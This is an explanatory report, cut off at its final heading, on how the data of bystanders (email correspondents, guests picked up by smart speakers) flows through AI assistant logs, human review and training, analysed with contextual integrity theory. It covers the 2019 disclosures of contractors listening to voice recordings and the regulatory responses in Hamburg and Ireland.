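# Bystander data in the training and review of personal AI assistants

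## Who the bystanders are and how to judge what happens to their data

A personal AI assistant is a program, today usually built on a large language model, that answers questions and carries out tasks for one person using that person's email, calendar, messages, photographs and, in some products, live sound and video. That person, the user, owns the account or device and accepted the provider's terms. Much of the user's material concerns bystanders, people whose data the assistant handles although they are not its users. Examples are the senders of the user's emails, the other participants in meetings, and anyone a kitchen microphone picks up.

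Providers improve their assistants partly through a feedback pipeline, in which they collect records of real use, pay people to read or listen to a sample, and turn the resulting ratings and corrections into training or test data. Users have at least clicked through a notice about this, but bystanders have agreed to nothing and often have no way of knowing that the pipeline includes their words.

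Suppose Ana emails her friend Ben three lines about a diagnosis, naming the illness and saying that treatment starts on the 14th. A few days later Ben, who has been travelling, asks his assistant what he has missed this week. The assistant searches his mailbox and reports two invoices, a moved dentist's appointment and bad news from Ana. Ana's email and Ben's question are both ordinary, and the answer is useful. If there is a problem, it lies in where the text goes next.

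### From Ben's question to the training set

An assistant that uses a language model captures data by copying it. The model has no standing knowledge of Ben's mailbox, which is a connected app, meaning a service he has let the assistant read. To answer him, the software fetches the week's messages and copies their text, including Ana's three lines word for word, into the model's input along with his question. Within seconds, Ana's news exists in the original email, the copy in the input and a new sentence about her in the model's reply. That sentence is derived data, which means any summary, excerpt or inference an assistant makes from source material. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) lists information from connected apps, chat summaries and the model's intermediate "thinking steps" among the data the company collects.

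The provider then stores a record of the exchange, and how much information about Ana it contains depends on an engineering choice. A minimal log keeps Ben's question and the answer, including the sentence about her but not her email. A fuller log, which engineers use to investigate problems, also keeps the fetched messages. If Ben later deletes the email, the copy in that log may well remain.

No company can pay people to read every conversation, so reviewers read a sample. The sample may be random, or it may favour conversations that an automated filter flagged or that users complained about. If the assistant garbles Ana's message and wrongly tells Ben that her sister is ill, and Ben clicks the thumbs-down button, he may make it more likely that a stranger will read what she wrote.

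Before the sample reaches a reviewer, the provider typically removes account identifiers such as Ben's name, address and account number. This protects Ben, because the reviewer sees an unnamed user asking about a week's mail. It does nothing for Ana, whose name is in the "from" line, the sign-off and the assistant's summary, next to the name of her illness. Only redaction, which removes or replaces identifying details inside the text itself, could help her, and it is a separate and harder task. Removing Ben's identifiers can even leave Ana slightly worse off. Once the record is no longer linked to his account, it remains even if he deletes his history, as Google acknowledges for chats that its outside reviewers have already seen. Ana has no account, so somebody would have to search the text to find her.

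Next, a human reviewer, either an employee or a contractor, rates the answer. Google's reviewers judge whether a response was low quality, inaccurate or harmful. Reviewers can't tell whether "bad news from Ana" is an accurate summary without reading what Ana wrote, so the more carefully a company wants to check summaries of private mail, the stronger its reason to show reviewers the mail. The reviewer may also write a better answer for the model to learn from. In Ben's case, that answer would probably include the illness and the date, and a stranger would then have written a new text about Ana's health.

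Developers use this material in several ways. They can train the model on the original input paired with the rewritten answer, in which case Ana's email may be part of the training example. They can also use many ratings to train a second model that scores answers, then tune the assistant to score well. Her email may then be among the texts from which the scoring model learned. Other records go into test sets that engineers run against each new version. The developer wants the assistant to learn a general lesson, such as putting personal news above invoices. Ana's diagnosis is incidental to that, but language models sometimes reproduce rare passages from their training text.

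The copies made at these stages (the log, the reviewer's copy, the training set and the test set) can each have their own retention period. Google, for example, keeps reviewed chats for up to three years. A developer also has no simple way to remove one example from a finished model. So Ana's exact words may be present from capture through rating and into the training data, and paraphrases of them may be present from the first answer onward. The trained model may contain a trace of them or nothing.

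### Kinds of bystander

*When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 58 studies of assistants designed for a single user and distinguishes two ways in which people who never use the assistant become involved in its operation. Some, like Ana, a correspondent, enter through information the user holds, such as emails, messages, calendars and documents. Others enter through sensing, when a microphone or camera picks them up. The paper calls this design habit the "single-user assumption". It notes that the standard chat format has one slot for human input, labelled "user". Nothing in that format marks Ana as a person with interests of her own.

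The people who enter through information include everyone in Ben's address book as well as the senders of emails. They also include people whom an email mentions. If Ana had added a fourth line saying that the condition is hereditary and that her brother should get tested, her brother would be in the record too, though he did not write to Ben and may never have heard of him. *IDP-Bench* (Hussain, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) calls people in his position "secondary subjects". It uses the broader term "interdependent privacy" for situations in which one person's privacy depends on what others choose to share, such as group photos, contact lists, calendar entries, shared locations and AI-generated meeting notes. It also cites a real case from a collection of chatbot conversations, in which a journalist pasted in WhatsApp messages containing other people's information to get help with an article.

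A device's sensors can pick up bystanders, such as a guest whose voice reaches a smart speaker or a passer-by in front of someone's camera glasses. Sometimes the user started the recording on purpose. Other recordings are false activations, which start although nobody meant to address the assistant, for instance because a noise resembled the wake phrase. In a false activation, neither the device's owner nor the guest chose to make the recording.

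These differences affect what each person could reasonably expect. Ana chose to email Ben and can reproach him if he is careless with what she wrote. The guest may have noticed the speaker on the shelf. The passer-by has no relationship with the person wearing the glasses and may not know that the glasses contain a camera.

Researchers have paid little attention to indirect involvement. Chen and colleagues coded 123 instances of involvement, of which 100 concerned people who dealt with an assistant directly, 15 concerned sensing, and only 8 concerned people in Ana's situation. They warn that these counts describe the literature, not how often each kind of involvement occurs in life.

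The model may also fail to recognize the brother as a bystander. Hussain and colleagues gave eight open models short stories about shared data. Six of the eight scored above 90% when asked whether the data belonged to several people, but the right answer was always yes, so the score proves little. Seven of the eight scored below 74% when asked to pick out the secondary subjects. The models came from the older Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families, and newer ones may do better.

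### Contextual integrity

Whether Ana has been wronged at any point along this path depends on what privacy is. Helen Nissenbaum's *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004) offers a theory that suits her case well, because it starts from the setting in which the information arose, regardless of who holds the account. Nissenbaum built on the political philosopher Michael Walzer's idea of separate "spheres of justice". People follow different rules about who may tell what to whom in medicine, friendship, school and work. On this view, whether a flow of information violates privacy depends on whether it breaches the legitimate norms of its setting.

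Nissenbaum (2019), in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, rejects any presumption against sharing. In her view, prospective tenants who show landlords their finances give up no privacy, because that flow of information is appropriate.

How to judge a use of bystander data depends on what counts as the setting. Nissenbaum (2015), in *Respecting Context to Protect Privacy*, argues that "context" has to mean a social domain. If it meant a technical platform or a business model, the company's own practice would determine what people may expect from the company. The setting for Ana's email is therefore friendship, not "email", and the assistant's terms of service do not define it.

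A full statement of a norm has five parameters. Three are people in particular roles: the sender, the recipient, and the subject (the person the information is about). Roles matter because Ben receives the email as a friend, and if he were also Ana's employer, he would owe her different things in each role. The fourth parameter is the type of information, such as a diagnosis or a plan for dinner. The fifth is the transmission principle, the condition under which the information is passed on: in confidence, with consent, for payment, as the law requires, or reciprocally, as between friends who tell each other things.

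Nissenbaum wants all five parameters specified because people who leave one out tend to miss the change that matters. Her example is a video camera in a public place. People can usually see who is looking at them, but they can't see who is watching through a camera, so the camera removes a transmission principle, reciprocity. Its defenders miss this change when they say that anybody walking by could have seen the same thing. Ana is in the same position with a reviewer, who can read her words without her knowing he is there.

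Four flows carry her news from her keyboard to the model.

| Parameter | Ana to Ben | Ben to assistant | Assistant to reviewer | Reviewed text to model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sender | Ana, as a friend | Ben, as account holder | The provider, from its records of Ben's use | The provider, as developer |
| Recipient | Ben, as a friend | The assistant and its provider, working for Ben | An employee or contractor, a stranger to both | A model in training and, potentially, its later users |
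| Subject | Ana | Ana; also Ben, who asks | Ana; Ben only as an unnamed user | Ana, unless someone has redacted her |
| Type of information | News of an illness | The email, then a summary of it | A work sample to grade: question, answer, perhaps the email | A training example with a rating or a rewritten answer |
| Transmission principle | In confidence, between friends | On Ben's instruction, under terms he accepted | For quality control, under the provider's rules; no notice to Ana | For product improvement; no notice to Ana and hard to undo |

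When Ben consults his assistant, the sender, the recipient and the transmission principle change, but the information is still essentially a friend's news. There is a fair precedent for this in the way people have long let secretaries and spouses open their post, which most correspondents probably put up with. A provider that used the email only to answer Ben would be doing something similar.

Review departs much further. The sender is now a company, the recipient is a stranger to both friends, and Ana's news is now a sample of the assistant's work. The reviewer may also learn more than Ana wrote. If Ben's calendar has an entry for driving her to a clinic on Tuesday and the assistant combines the two, the summary tells the reviewer both that she is ill and where she will be. Nissenbaum uses the metaphor of a "data food chain" for this kind of move from raw data to inferences, and she treats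 it as an open question in each case whether the norms for the raw data are enough for the inferences.

The recipient is hard to name in training because a model is not a party in the ordinary sense. It may be more accurate to list the company and anyone who could later extract the information from the model. Ana as subject is the only entry that stays the same across all four columns. Removing Ben's account name changes the part of the subject row that concerns Ben.

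A single company may host the mailbox, run the assistant and train the model, in which case the data never passes to another company. Nissenbaum's collaborator Anupam Datta has urged her to add use as a sixth parameter, and she writes that she is increasingly persuaded. But an analyst can already capture the difference with the existing five by treating carrying Ben's mail and collecting training examples as separate roles of the same company.

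After writing out the flows, the analyst compares the new flow with the established norms. If they conflict, the analyst presumes that the new flow is a violation and that the old norm should stand. Nissenbaum defends this presumption by arguing that a long-standing norm is already a compromise among many interests, though she concedes that critics may see in it only the preferences of the powerful.

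The strictness of the comparison depends on how it treats flows that no norm covers. Nissenbaum accepts any flow that does not violate a norm. *Operationalizing Contextual Integrity in Privacy-Conscious Assistants* (Ghalebikesabi, Bagdasaryan and colleagues, 2024) also requires that at least one norm allow the flow. Both rules forbid showing the diagnosis to a reviewer, since a friend who learns such a thing in confidence may not let strangers read it. If Ana had only suggested lunch on Friday, the rules would disagree. Hardly anyone has a settled norm for or against a stranger reading that, so the reviewer could read the email under Nissenbaum's rule but not under the stricter one. The same disagreement would arise over a large part of any real mailbox, which is more like the lunch suggestion than the diagnosis.

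A mismatch leads to the second stage of the test, an investigation with three layers. *Privacy in Context*, Nissenbaum's short 2007 statement of the theory, describes a violation as "a warning signal", a reason to investigate a change that may turn out to be desirable. When a practice has no obvious predecessor to compare it with, Nissenbaum now thinks an evaluator can map the five parameters and go straight to the three layers.

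The layer of interests concerns who gains and who loses. Ben and other users get better summaries, and the company gets a better product. Ana is the one whose information is exposed, but she also gains something, because a better assistant is less likely to garble or bury her news.

The layer of ethical and political values covers fairness, autonomy, and freedom of thought and speech. One could object that Ana had no say in bearing a risk for other people's benefit, and this objection would hold even if no harm resulted.

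The remaining layer, which is the most distinctive part of the theory, concerns the purposes of the setting. Nissenbaum's main illustration is medicine. Patients who fear that their records will be shared may lie to doctors or stay away, which harms other people's health as well as their own. The same reasoning can favour disclosure, as when doctors report infections to public health officials against a patient's wishes. The purposes of friendship include candour and support. If Ana came to expect that a reviewer would read her emails, she might write "call me" and leave the rest out. But an assistant that reliably lists her email first among Ben's priorities for the week helps him to be a friend to her. Anyone defending review therefore has to show how much it improves that help, and whether the developer could have learned the same thing without her email.

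Researchers who apply the theory to AI have mostly tested the flow of information from the assistant to third parties. Ghalebikesabi and colleagues studied assistants that fill in web forms, and measured whether they gave away more of the user's information than the form required. Goel and Gurevych (2026), in *Capable but Careless*, tested 15 agents that operate a computer on a user's behalf and found that 12 of them leaked inappropriate information in more than half of the scenarios. These failures are serious, but an assistant could leak nothing in either test while its provider copied Ana's email into a reviewer's queue.

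### Control, consent and the person who clicked "agree"

An older family of theories equates privacy with control. Shmatikov's lecture slides, *0x1A Great Papers in Computer Security*, quote Charles Fried's definition of privacy as "the control we have over information about ourselves". By that definition, Ana has a strong claim, because the information is about her. In practice, companies and lawmakers have turned control into "notice and choice", in which the provider publishes its terms and whoever sets up the account accepts them, so Ben ends up controlling information about Ana.

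Nissenbaum (2011), in *A Contextual Approach to Privacy Online*, argues that the notice-and-consent model is basically flawed because it assumes a person can understand everything relevant when making a bargain with a data collector. With a mailbox assistant, a bystander whose messages are in the mailbox is not a party to that bargain at all, and better-written policies would not fix this.

Barocas and Nissenbaum (2014), in *Big Data's End Run Around Procedural Privacy Protections*, describe a related effect they call the "tyranny of the minority", in which the few people who volunteer information in effect decide for the rest. The American retailer Target studied the purchases of customers who had joined its baby-shower registry and used the pattern it found to guess which of its other customers were pregnant. Ben's case is more direct because he supplies Ana's own words. Barocas and Nissenbaum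 also argue that even perfect removal of identifiers would leave open whether a given use of the data is legitimate. They do not want to abolish consent or anonymity. They draw a comparison with medical research, where a review board has to approve a study before any patient sees a consent form.

Requiring Ana's consent as well would be impractical as a general rule. If every flow needed the subject's consent, Ben would have to write to everyone in his inbox before asking his assistant what he had missed, and his spam filter would need consent for the messages it checked. Under contextual integrity, consent is only one transmission principle among many, and plenty of ordinary flows are appropriate without it. For the same reason, Ben's consent cannot make a flow appropriate when the norm that governs it is a confidence he owes to somebody else.

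*The Danger of Contextual Integrity*, a 2025 critique, concedes that the theory may now be the dominant account of privacy among policy-minded scholars in law and computer science, while American privacy statutes, most of them state laws, still rest largely on notice and choice. Under such rules, the provider mainly has to consider what it told Ben.

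## The 2019 disclosures that people listened to smart-speaker recordings

In 2019, journalists revealed that Amazon, Google, Apple, Microsoft and Facebook were paying people to listen to recordings of their customers. Most of the recordings came from voice assistants on phones and smart speakers. The companies had told customers, in varying detail, that they used voice data to improve their products. They had not made clear that human reviewers would hear some of it, and they had given customers' guests no notice.

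### From Alexa to Messenger

Bloomberg published the first report, on Amazon's assistant Alexa, in April, drawing on accounts from seven people who had worked on the review programme. The Arkansas Democrat-Gazette (2019) ran a version of it. Thousands of employees and contractors, in offices from Boston to Bucharest, transcribed clips and added notes that Amazon fed back into the software. One reviewer in Boston searched the recordings for phrases such as "Taylor Swift" and noted that the speaker meant the singer. Two workers in Bucharest said each reviewer handled up to 1,000 clips in a nine-hour shift. Amazon said it annotated "an extremely small sample" of recordings but gave no percentage.

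Most of the clips were dull, but reviewers also heard a woman singing in the shower, a child screaming for help and what two of them believed was a sexual assault. They shared files in internal chat rooms, sometimes to get help with an unclear word and sometimes because a recording was funny. Two employees in Romania asked what to do about distressing clips and were told that it was not Amazon's job to interfere. Amazon said in its FAQ that it used requests to train its speech systems, but not that people listened to them. Customers could refuse to let Amazon use their recordings to develop new features, but reviewers might still hear them.

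In July VRT NWS, the Flemish public broadcaster's news service, reported on Google Assistant in *Google employees are eavesdropping, even in your living room*. Its reporters listened to more than a thousand clips, and a worker at a Google subcontractor showed them the review system. Reviewers corrected an automatic transcript, noted whether the speaker was a man, a woman or a child, and wrote down every cough. Thousands of people worldwide did this work, about a dozen of them on Dutch recordings. Google said reviewers heard around 0.2% of the audio.

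The reporters counted 153 clips, roughly 15% of those they heard, in which nobody had clearly said "Okay Google", though leaked clips may not be typical. These included bedroom conversations, parents talking to their children, arguments and professional phone calls. One reviewer had to describe a recording of a woman in obvious distress, and sources told VRT NWS that they had no clear guidelines for such cases. Their only specific instructions on sensitive material concerned account numbers and passwords. Google's terms disclosed that it recorded and stored what people said to the Assistant, but not that human reviewers listened to the recordings.

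Later that month, a contractor described similar work on Apple's Siri to The Guardian. According to MIT Technology Review's summary, Apple's "graders" transcribed recordings and judged whether someone had activated Siri deliberately, whether Siri could help and whether its response was appropriate. They regularly heard drug deals, medical details and people having sex. VentureBeat reported that the sound of a zip, the word "Syria" or raising an Apple Watch at a certain angle could start a recording by accident. Accidental recordings on the Watch could last 30 seconds. Apple later said that it had graded less than 0.2% of Siri requests. MacRumors' *Apple Contractors Listened to 1,000+ Siri Recordings Per Shift* (2019) relayed an Irish Examiner account of the workload of contractors at the firm Globetech. According to MacRumors, The Guardian's source also criticized Apple for not properly disclosing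 the practice.

In August, the technology news site Motherboard reported that contractors listened to recordings from Skype's translation feature and from Microsoft's assistant, Cortana. Motherboard had obtained some of the clips, which included conversations between people. For each Skype clip, the contractor chose the most accurate of several machine translations or wrote a better one. The clips usually lasted five to ten seconds. People in them spoke intimately to loved ones or discussed their weight and their relationships, and the contractor who leaked the files had also heard what could "clearly be described as phone sex". In its explanations of the service, Microsoft said that it analysed conversations but did not say that people did this work. In its statement to Motherboard, the company did not give the share of recordings sampled for review.

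Some of these reviewers worked from home. Sophos, a security company, later described a former contractor who had reviewed clips at home in Beijing. He said new contractors received their login details in unencrypted emails, and everyone who joined in the same year had the same password. *Microsoft Listened to Xbox Players, Including Children, Contractors Say* (Morris, 2019) covered another report, about recordings from Kinect, the microphone and camera accessory for Microsoft's games console.

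Bloomberg's August report on Facebook concerned voice chats in the Messenger app rather than a voice assistant. Frier (2019), in *Facebook Stops Recording Users’ Audio, as Contract Transcriptionists Express Ethical Concerns*, wrote that hundreds of contractors had transcribed the chats to check whether Facebook's software had interpreted them correctly. Nobody told the contractors where the audio came from or why Facebook wanted it, and some thought the work unethical. Facebook had not told users that outsiders might listen, and it did not publish what share of the chats it sampled either.

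Facebook said that the affected users had chosen to have their voice chats transcribed. The feature was off by default, but SiliconANGLE's *Facebook has been listening to and transcribing Messenger voice chats* (2019) pointed out that one person in a chat could turn it on without the other's agreement. *Facebook Contractors Transcribed Conversations Between Users* (2019) quotes Facebook's help page, which warned users that turning the feature off would not stop someone else in the chat from seeing transcriptions.

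### Why a speaker records people who never addressed it

A smart speaker has to listen all the time to detect its wake word, such as "Alexa" or "Hey Siri". Software on the device analyses every sound nearby and estimates how likely it is to be the wake word. If the likelihood is high enough, a light comes on and the device starts sending audio to the company's servers. A false activation happens when the software mistakes another sound for the wake word. The manufacturer can reduce these mistakes by making the software stricter, but the speaker will then miss the real wake word more often.

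Accidental triggers can be hard to foresee. Alexa's reviewers found that the French "avec sa" could be mistaken for "Alexa", and the Spanish "hecho" for "Echo", an alternative wake word. *Unacceptable, where is my privacy?* (2020), an academic study of accidental triggers, cites earlier work in which "cocaine noodles" woke Google's assistant.

In *When Speakers Are All Ears*, Dubois, Kolcun and colleagues (2020) at Northeastern University in Boston and Imperial College London measured how often this happens. They put a Google Home Mini, an Apple HomePod, a Harman Kardon Invoke running Cortana, and four Amazon Echo Dots from two generations in a soundproofed cabinet. They played 134 hours of television from 12 Netflix shows, including *The West Wing*, *Narcos* and *Gilmore Girls*, at about the volume of casual conversation. The shows contained just over a million words of dialogue. The researchers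 played everything twice in Boston and twice in London, where the Invoke was not on sale.

A camera filmed the speakers' lights. Whenever one came on, the researchers searched the subtitles from the 20 seconds before and after, and counted a false activation if the wake word did not appear. They also checked the lists of recordings that Amazon and Google show to account holders. The two methods agreed in more than 96% of cases, so when a light came on, the company had nearly always stored a recording on its server.

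In Boston, the Invoke and the older Echo Dot with the wake word "Echo" had the highest rates, at 0.40 false activations an hour, followed by the HomePod at 0.38, according to Dubois and colleagues' published summary. The highest rate for any single show was 0.95 an hour, for the older Echo Dot during *Riverdale*. At 0.40 an hour, a full day of uninterrupted dialogue would produce nine or ten false activations. That is probably too high for a single playing, because the researchers combined the distinct activations from two playings and divided by the length of one. The true figure for these devices is between five and ten a day. Newspapers had already reported a figure of up to 19 a day from Dubois and colleagues' preliminary results, which the later analysis replaced.

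Most recordings were short. On the HomePod, half lasted at least four seconds and a tenth lasted ten seconds or more. Ten seconds is long enough for someone to name an illness and say when treatment starts. The researchers found no sign that the speakers recorded constantly or responded to secret wake words. Most false activations did not recur reliably when the researchers replayed the same passage, so a household could not learn which phrases to avoid.

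Playing television in a cabinet only approximates family life, since real kitchens are noisier and people talk over one another. The speakers also date from 2019 or earlier, and newer models may make fewer mistakes. But the experiment does show that ordinary devices regularly activated by mistake. Dubois and colleagues also noted that a speaker can record bystanders who never accepted its privacy policy, even if its owner did.

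### How many recordings 0.2% can be

Whether a sample of 0.2%, or one recording in 500, is negligible depends on how many recordings there are. The companies have not published the numbers needed to work this out, so the calculation below rests on assumptions, each of which can be replaced with a better figure. It treats all smart speakers as if one company ran them, and counts only those sold worldwide in 2018, which the market researcher Canalys put at 78 million, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette.

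| Step | Assumption | Result per day |
|---|---|---|
| Speakers in use | 78 million, one year's sales | |
| False activations | Each speaker hears three hours of speech or television a day and makes 0.1 mistakes an hour, a quarter of the worst rate in the experiment | 23.4 million recordings |
| Human review | Reviewers hear 0.2% of recordings, and false activations are as likely to be in the sample as real requests | 46,800 reviewed |
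| Live speech | Half contain people in the room, and half contain only television, music or noise | 23,400 reviewed |
| Guests | One in ten of those includes somebody from outside the household | 2,340 reviewed |

On these assumptions, reviewers would hear about 8.5 million recordings a year of people who were not addressing any device, including about 850,000 that captured a guest. Each smart speaker would make about 55 false recordings of live speech a year, and the chance that a reviewer would hear at least one of them is roughly one in ten.

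The assumption about even sampling is the weakest. A company that recognizes false activations on its servers can delete them before it draws the sample, and Google said in 2019 that it did so whenever it noticed one. If such a filter caught nine in ten, the yearly total would fall to about 850,000, of which 85,000 would include a guest. But evidence from inside the review programmes suggests that many still reached reviewers. One of Bloomberg's sources said that Alexa's reviewers each transcribed as many as 100 recordings a day that began by accident or without any wake word. If just 500 of Amazon's thousands of reviewers had each handled half that number, they would have transcribed 25,000 a day for Alexa alone.

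### The companies' defence

Google gave the fullest defence in *More information about our processes to safeguard speech data* (July 2019). It said that reviewers heard only about 0.2% of audio, that the clips were not associated with user accounts, and that the work was necessary for the Assistant to understand many languages, accents and dialects. Amazon and Apple similarly said that their samples were small and that reviewers were not given users' identities.

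Reviewing a small sample reduces the chance that a reviewer will hear any particular guest, but it doesn't affect whether a reviewer should hear the guest at all. Under contextual integrity, the relevant flow of information is from one person to another across a kitchen table, and no norm of hospitality allows a third party in another country to transcribe the conversation. A company that did this to one guest in 500 would still be breaking the norm, though less often.

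The point about account names is even weaker, because removing the owner's name does not stop a guest from being identified by what people say. VRT NWS reporters tracked down speakers from addresses and other details in the clips, and a couple in Waasmunster immediately recognized the voices of their son and grandchild. Reviewers had to look up unfamiliar names and addresses on Google or Facebook to spell them correctly in transcripts, and they often discovered who was speaking, despite the companies' promises of anonymity.

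Amazon had not removed all identifying information even for device owners, since its reviewers saw a first name, an account number and the device's serial number. Two weeks after its first report, Bloomberg added that some team members had access to users' geographic coordinates. Price (2019) reported in *Amazon Workers Are Listening to What You Tell Alexa* that they could easily type these into mapping software and find a customer's home address. Anyone visiting that home would also be easier to identify.

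Accuracy is the best argument of the three. Speech software works worse for people whose accents are rare in its training data, and someone has to supply correct transcripts for it to improve. The experiment with television dialogue gives this argument some unexpected support. *Narcos*, which has a lot of Spanish dialogue, caused more false activations per word than any other show, and Dubois and colleagues concluded that people who do not speak English clearly may run a greater risk of being recorded by accident. So the people whom the software serves worst may benefit most from review and also be harmed most by it.

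A developer can train software to understand accents using requests that people address to the device, or recordings from paid volunteers. Accidental recordings are useful for teaching the software not to make them. Apple's graders had to judge whether the user had intended to wake Siri, which they couldn't do without listening to at least the start of the clip. A guest who dislikes false activations has some interest in this work too.

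That purpose justifies a reviewer in hearing enough to mark the clip as a mistake, but not in transcribing the conversation. Amazon nevertheless required its reviewers to transcribe every clip, including those recorded by mistake. Google said it told its reviewers to transcribe only what people had directed at Google and to leave out background conversations. Google's rule is better, but it is hard to reconcile with the account of the reviewer who had to describe the woman in distress. The university researchers found hundreds of these errors using only Netflix shows, so developers can also find many of them without using anyone's private conversations.

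The other party in a Messenger voice chat has a different complaint, since nothing was recorded by accident. Both people knew that their words were passing through Facebook's app, but they were speaking to each other, and a contractor heard both because one of them had wanted a transcript. Using software to transcribe a friend's voice message is arguably no stranger than asking someone to read a letter aloud. Sending the friend's voice to an outsourcing firm goes further, and even the person who switched on transcription did not know about it. *Facebook Contractors Transcribed Conversations Between Users* compares the practice to phone tapping, and adds that even where the law lets one party to a call consent to recording, the person who records is usually one of those talking, not the phone company.

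Companies have no practical way to ask every guest near a smart speaker for permission, but Facebook could have asked both people in a Messenger chat before it sent anything to a contractor, because both had accounts and were using the same app. Skype's case is similar when both callers used Skype, although the person at the other end of a translated call would at least have heard the translation and known that software was involved.

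### What the companies changed, and the settings in 2026

The companies responded quickly, and European regulators soon began asking questions. By mid-August 2019, Amazon had said it would let users opt out of human review, which stayed on by default. Facebook said it had paused human review of audio and would no longer transcribe users' recordings. Microsoft at first defended its practice. Windows Central's *Microsoft contractors reportedly listen to Skype phone sex calls (update)* (2019) reported that the company had confirmed that employees and vendors might listen to Skype and Cortana audio. Sophos reported that Microsoft later moved the work to secure sites outside China.

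Google and Apple went further and apologized. In September, Google announced in *Doing more to protect your privacy with the Assistant* that it would resume human review, which it had paused worldwide, only for users who confirmed that they wanted Google to store their audio. The audio storage setting would mention human reviewers. Google also promised to keep more unintentional recordings out of review and to let owners adjust how readily a speaker responds to its wake phrase.

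Apple had suspended grading by early August (Consumer Reports, 2019). Apple's *Improving Siri's privacy protections* (2019) then said that the company would stop keeping audio by default, review recordings only from users who opted in, and allow only its own employees to listen. The employees would also "work to delete" any recording that Siri had started by mistake. Apple ended its contract with Globetech for this work, and more than 300 contractors may have lost their jobs. Employees are easier to supervise than workers at an outside firm, but both are strangers to a guest whose voice is recorded.

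In 2026, Google and Apple still do not store their assistants' audio recordings by default. Google saves them only if users tick a box for voice and audio activity. For training, it collects audio samples with users' explicit consent and also uses federated learning, in which devices help train a model without sending their recordings to a central collection. Apple stores audio only if the user has opted in to a setting called Improve Siri and Dictation, according to its *Siri, Dictation & Privacy*.

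The companies treat text differently from audio. Human reviewers, including people at outside companies, read and annotate the text of Assistant queries after Google has separated it from the user's account. Apple stores transcripts of what people say to Siri by default and may keep them for up to two years. It may have people review some of them, and it can keep those for longer. This is consistent with Apple's 2019 announcement that it would continue to use transcripts. But if Siri wakes by mistake and transcribes a guest's sentence, deleting the audio removes the recording of the guest's voice and may leave the words.

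Apple's *Improve Siri and Dictation & Privacy*, dated October 2026, still allows only Apple employees to review audio from users who opt in. Reviewers may also see the names of the user's contacts if they need them to judge a response. The terms do not repeat the 2019 commitment to delete recordings that Siri started by mistake, though Apple may well still delete them.

Making review opt-in instead of the default has probably kept more guests' recordings from being reviewed than any other change, because most people leave settings alone. But the choice still belongs to the owner. According to Apple's *Turn Improve Siri & Dictation on or off*, a HomePod copies the setting from the iPhone or iPad used to set it up, and only the person who manages the home in Apple's Home app can change it. A guest, or even a flatmate who uses the speaker every day, has to find out what that person chose and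 ask them to change it.

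## What regulators and legal settlements established about voice recordings

The disclosures of 2019 led to official inquiries and lawsuits in Europe and the United States. Most ended in something weaker than a ruling against a company, or have not ended, though news reports have often treated them all as rulings. A finding is a decision by a court or an authority that somebody broke the law. An authority that opens an inquiry has decided only that a question is worth investigating. In guidance, regulators explain how they read the law in general, and in a settlement the parties end a dispute, usually without any admission by the defendant. Hamburg's procedure against Google came closest to a finding, but it was a provisional measure.

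### Hamburg stops the reviews for three months

Under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), one national authority normally oversees a company's cross-border data processing. For Google, this is the Irish Data Protection Commission, because Google's European headquarters is in Ireland. Google sent the Irish authority a breach notification after the VRT NWS report in July 2019, according to CDRinfo's *Irish Privacy Watchdog to Review How Google Protects Assistant Data* (2019).

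Hamburg's data protection commissioner, Johannes Caspar, acted without waiting for Ireland. He invoked Article 66 of the GDPR, which lets any national authority act in exceptional circumstances even when another authority is in charge, according to the German privacy blog datenschutz notizen. Such measures apply only in the authority's own territory and last at most three months. This was apparently the first use of the power, according to a news report reproduced in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Google ordered to halt human review of voice AI recordings*.

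Accounts differ on whether Hamburg issued an order. The Associated Press reported that Google gave an assurance after Caspar had opened proceedings, and The Local's *Germany orders Google to stop listening in on audio recordings* (2019) described Google as pre-empting a legal order. Google said it had told the authority on 26 July that the reviews had already stopped. But the authority's annual report, HmbBfDI's *28. Tätigkeitsbericht Datenschutz* (2020), states that it prohibited the reviews for three months and that Google complied. The difference has some legal weight because a company can obtain a court ruling by challenging a formal order, but not by challenging its own voluntary pause.

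Android Central's *Google ordered to pause transcription of recordings from Assistant in EU* quotes Caspar as saying at the time that there were "considerable doubts" about whether Google Assistant complied with the GDPR. The annual report's chapter on voice assistants records no fine and no final decision on whether the earlier reviews had been unlawful.

The authority wrote that the risks potentially affect everyone in the room whose voice the device picks up, such as family members, flatmates, colleagues and visitors. But its conditions for resuming the reviews concerned only users. Google had to get users' active consent before storing audio and warn them about false activations and unnoticed recordings. Google's *So verbessern wir den Schutz eurer Privatsphäre bei Assistant* announced the opt-in to German customers.

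The Hamburg authority also questioned Facebook about the transcription of Messenger voice messages and found that it had affected bystanders. Facebook had not offered the feature in the EU. But when someone in Europe sent a voice message to a friend in the United States, the friend could have it transcribed, and it could then enter Facebook's quality control. Facebook counted five affected people in Germany, who could not have switched the feature on themselves. Facebook's Irish company said it was not responsible for the feature, and the American parent company maintained that the GDPR did not apply to it. When the Hamburg authority published its report, the European authorities were still planning a joint response.

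In his report, Caspar is openly frustrated with this system. By the end of 2019, the second year of the GDPR, no authority had imposed a sanction on a large global provider in a cross-border case. The other authorities have nothing to vote on unless the lead authority submits a draft decision.

### Ireland's questions to Google and Apple

In November 2019, Dale Sunderland, a deputy commissioner of the Irish authority, told a parliamentary committee that it was "currently engaging" with Google, Apple and Microsoft about how they were meeting their obligations. Luxembourg's authority was responsible for Amazon's Alexa. According to the transcript, Oireachtas' *Data Collection by Digital Assistants* (2019), Sunderland called human review a common method and "not inherently problematic or contentious". Companies still needed a legal ground, such as consent or legitimate interests, and had to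 explain the practice and protect the recordings. Sunderland welcomed the changes that several companies had made and wanted them to do more to prevent false activations.

At the same hearing, Benjamin Cowan, a researcher at University College Dublin, pointed out that a smart speaker in a kitchen records bystanders, including neighbours, visiting relatives and children, none of whom have consented. He called for new ways of obtaining consent. When the committee's chair then asked about visitors, Sunderland talked mainly about clearer settings for users and the right to request one's own data.

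The authority contacted Apple again in May 2020, after Thomas Le Bonniec, who had reviewed Siri recordings for a contractor in Ireland, publicly appealed to it. MacRumors' *Irish Regulators 'in Contact' With Apple Over Siri Quality Control Program* (2020) quoted the authority as saying that Apple had "made some changes" in 2019 and that the authority had sent it further questions. Neither the testimony nor the later statement contains a finding that Google or Apple broke the law, and it is unclear whether the authority reached a formal conclusion about either company.

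### What the European guidelines ask for

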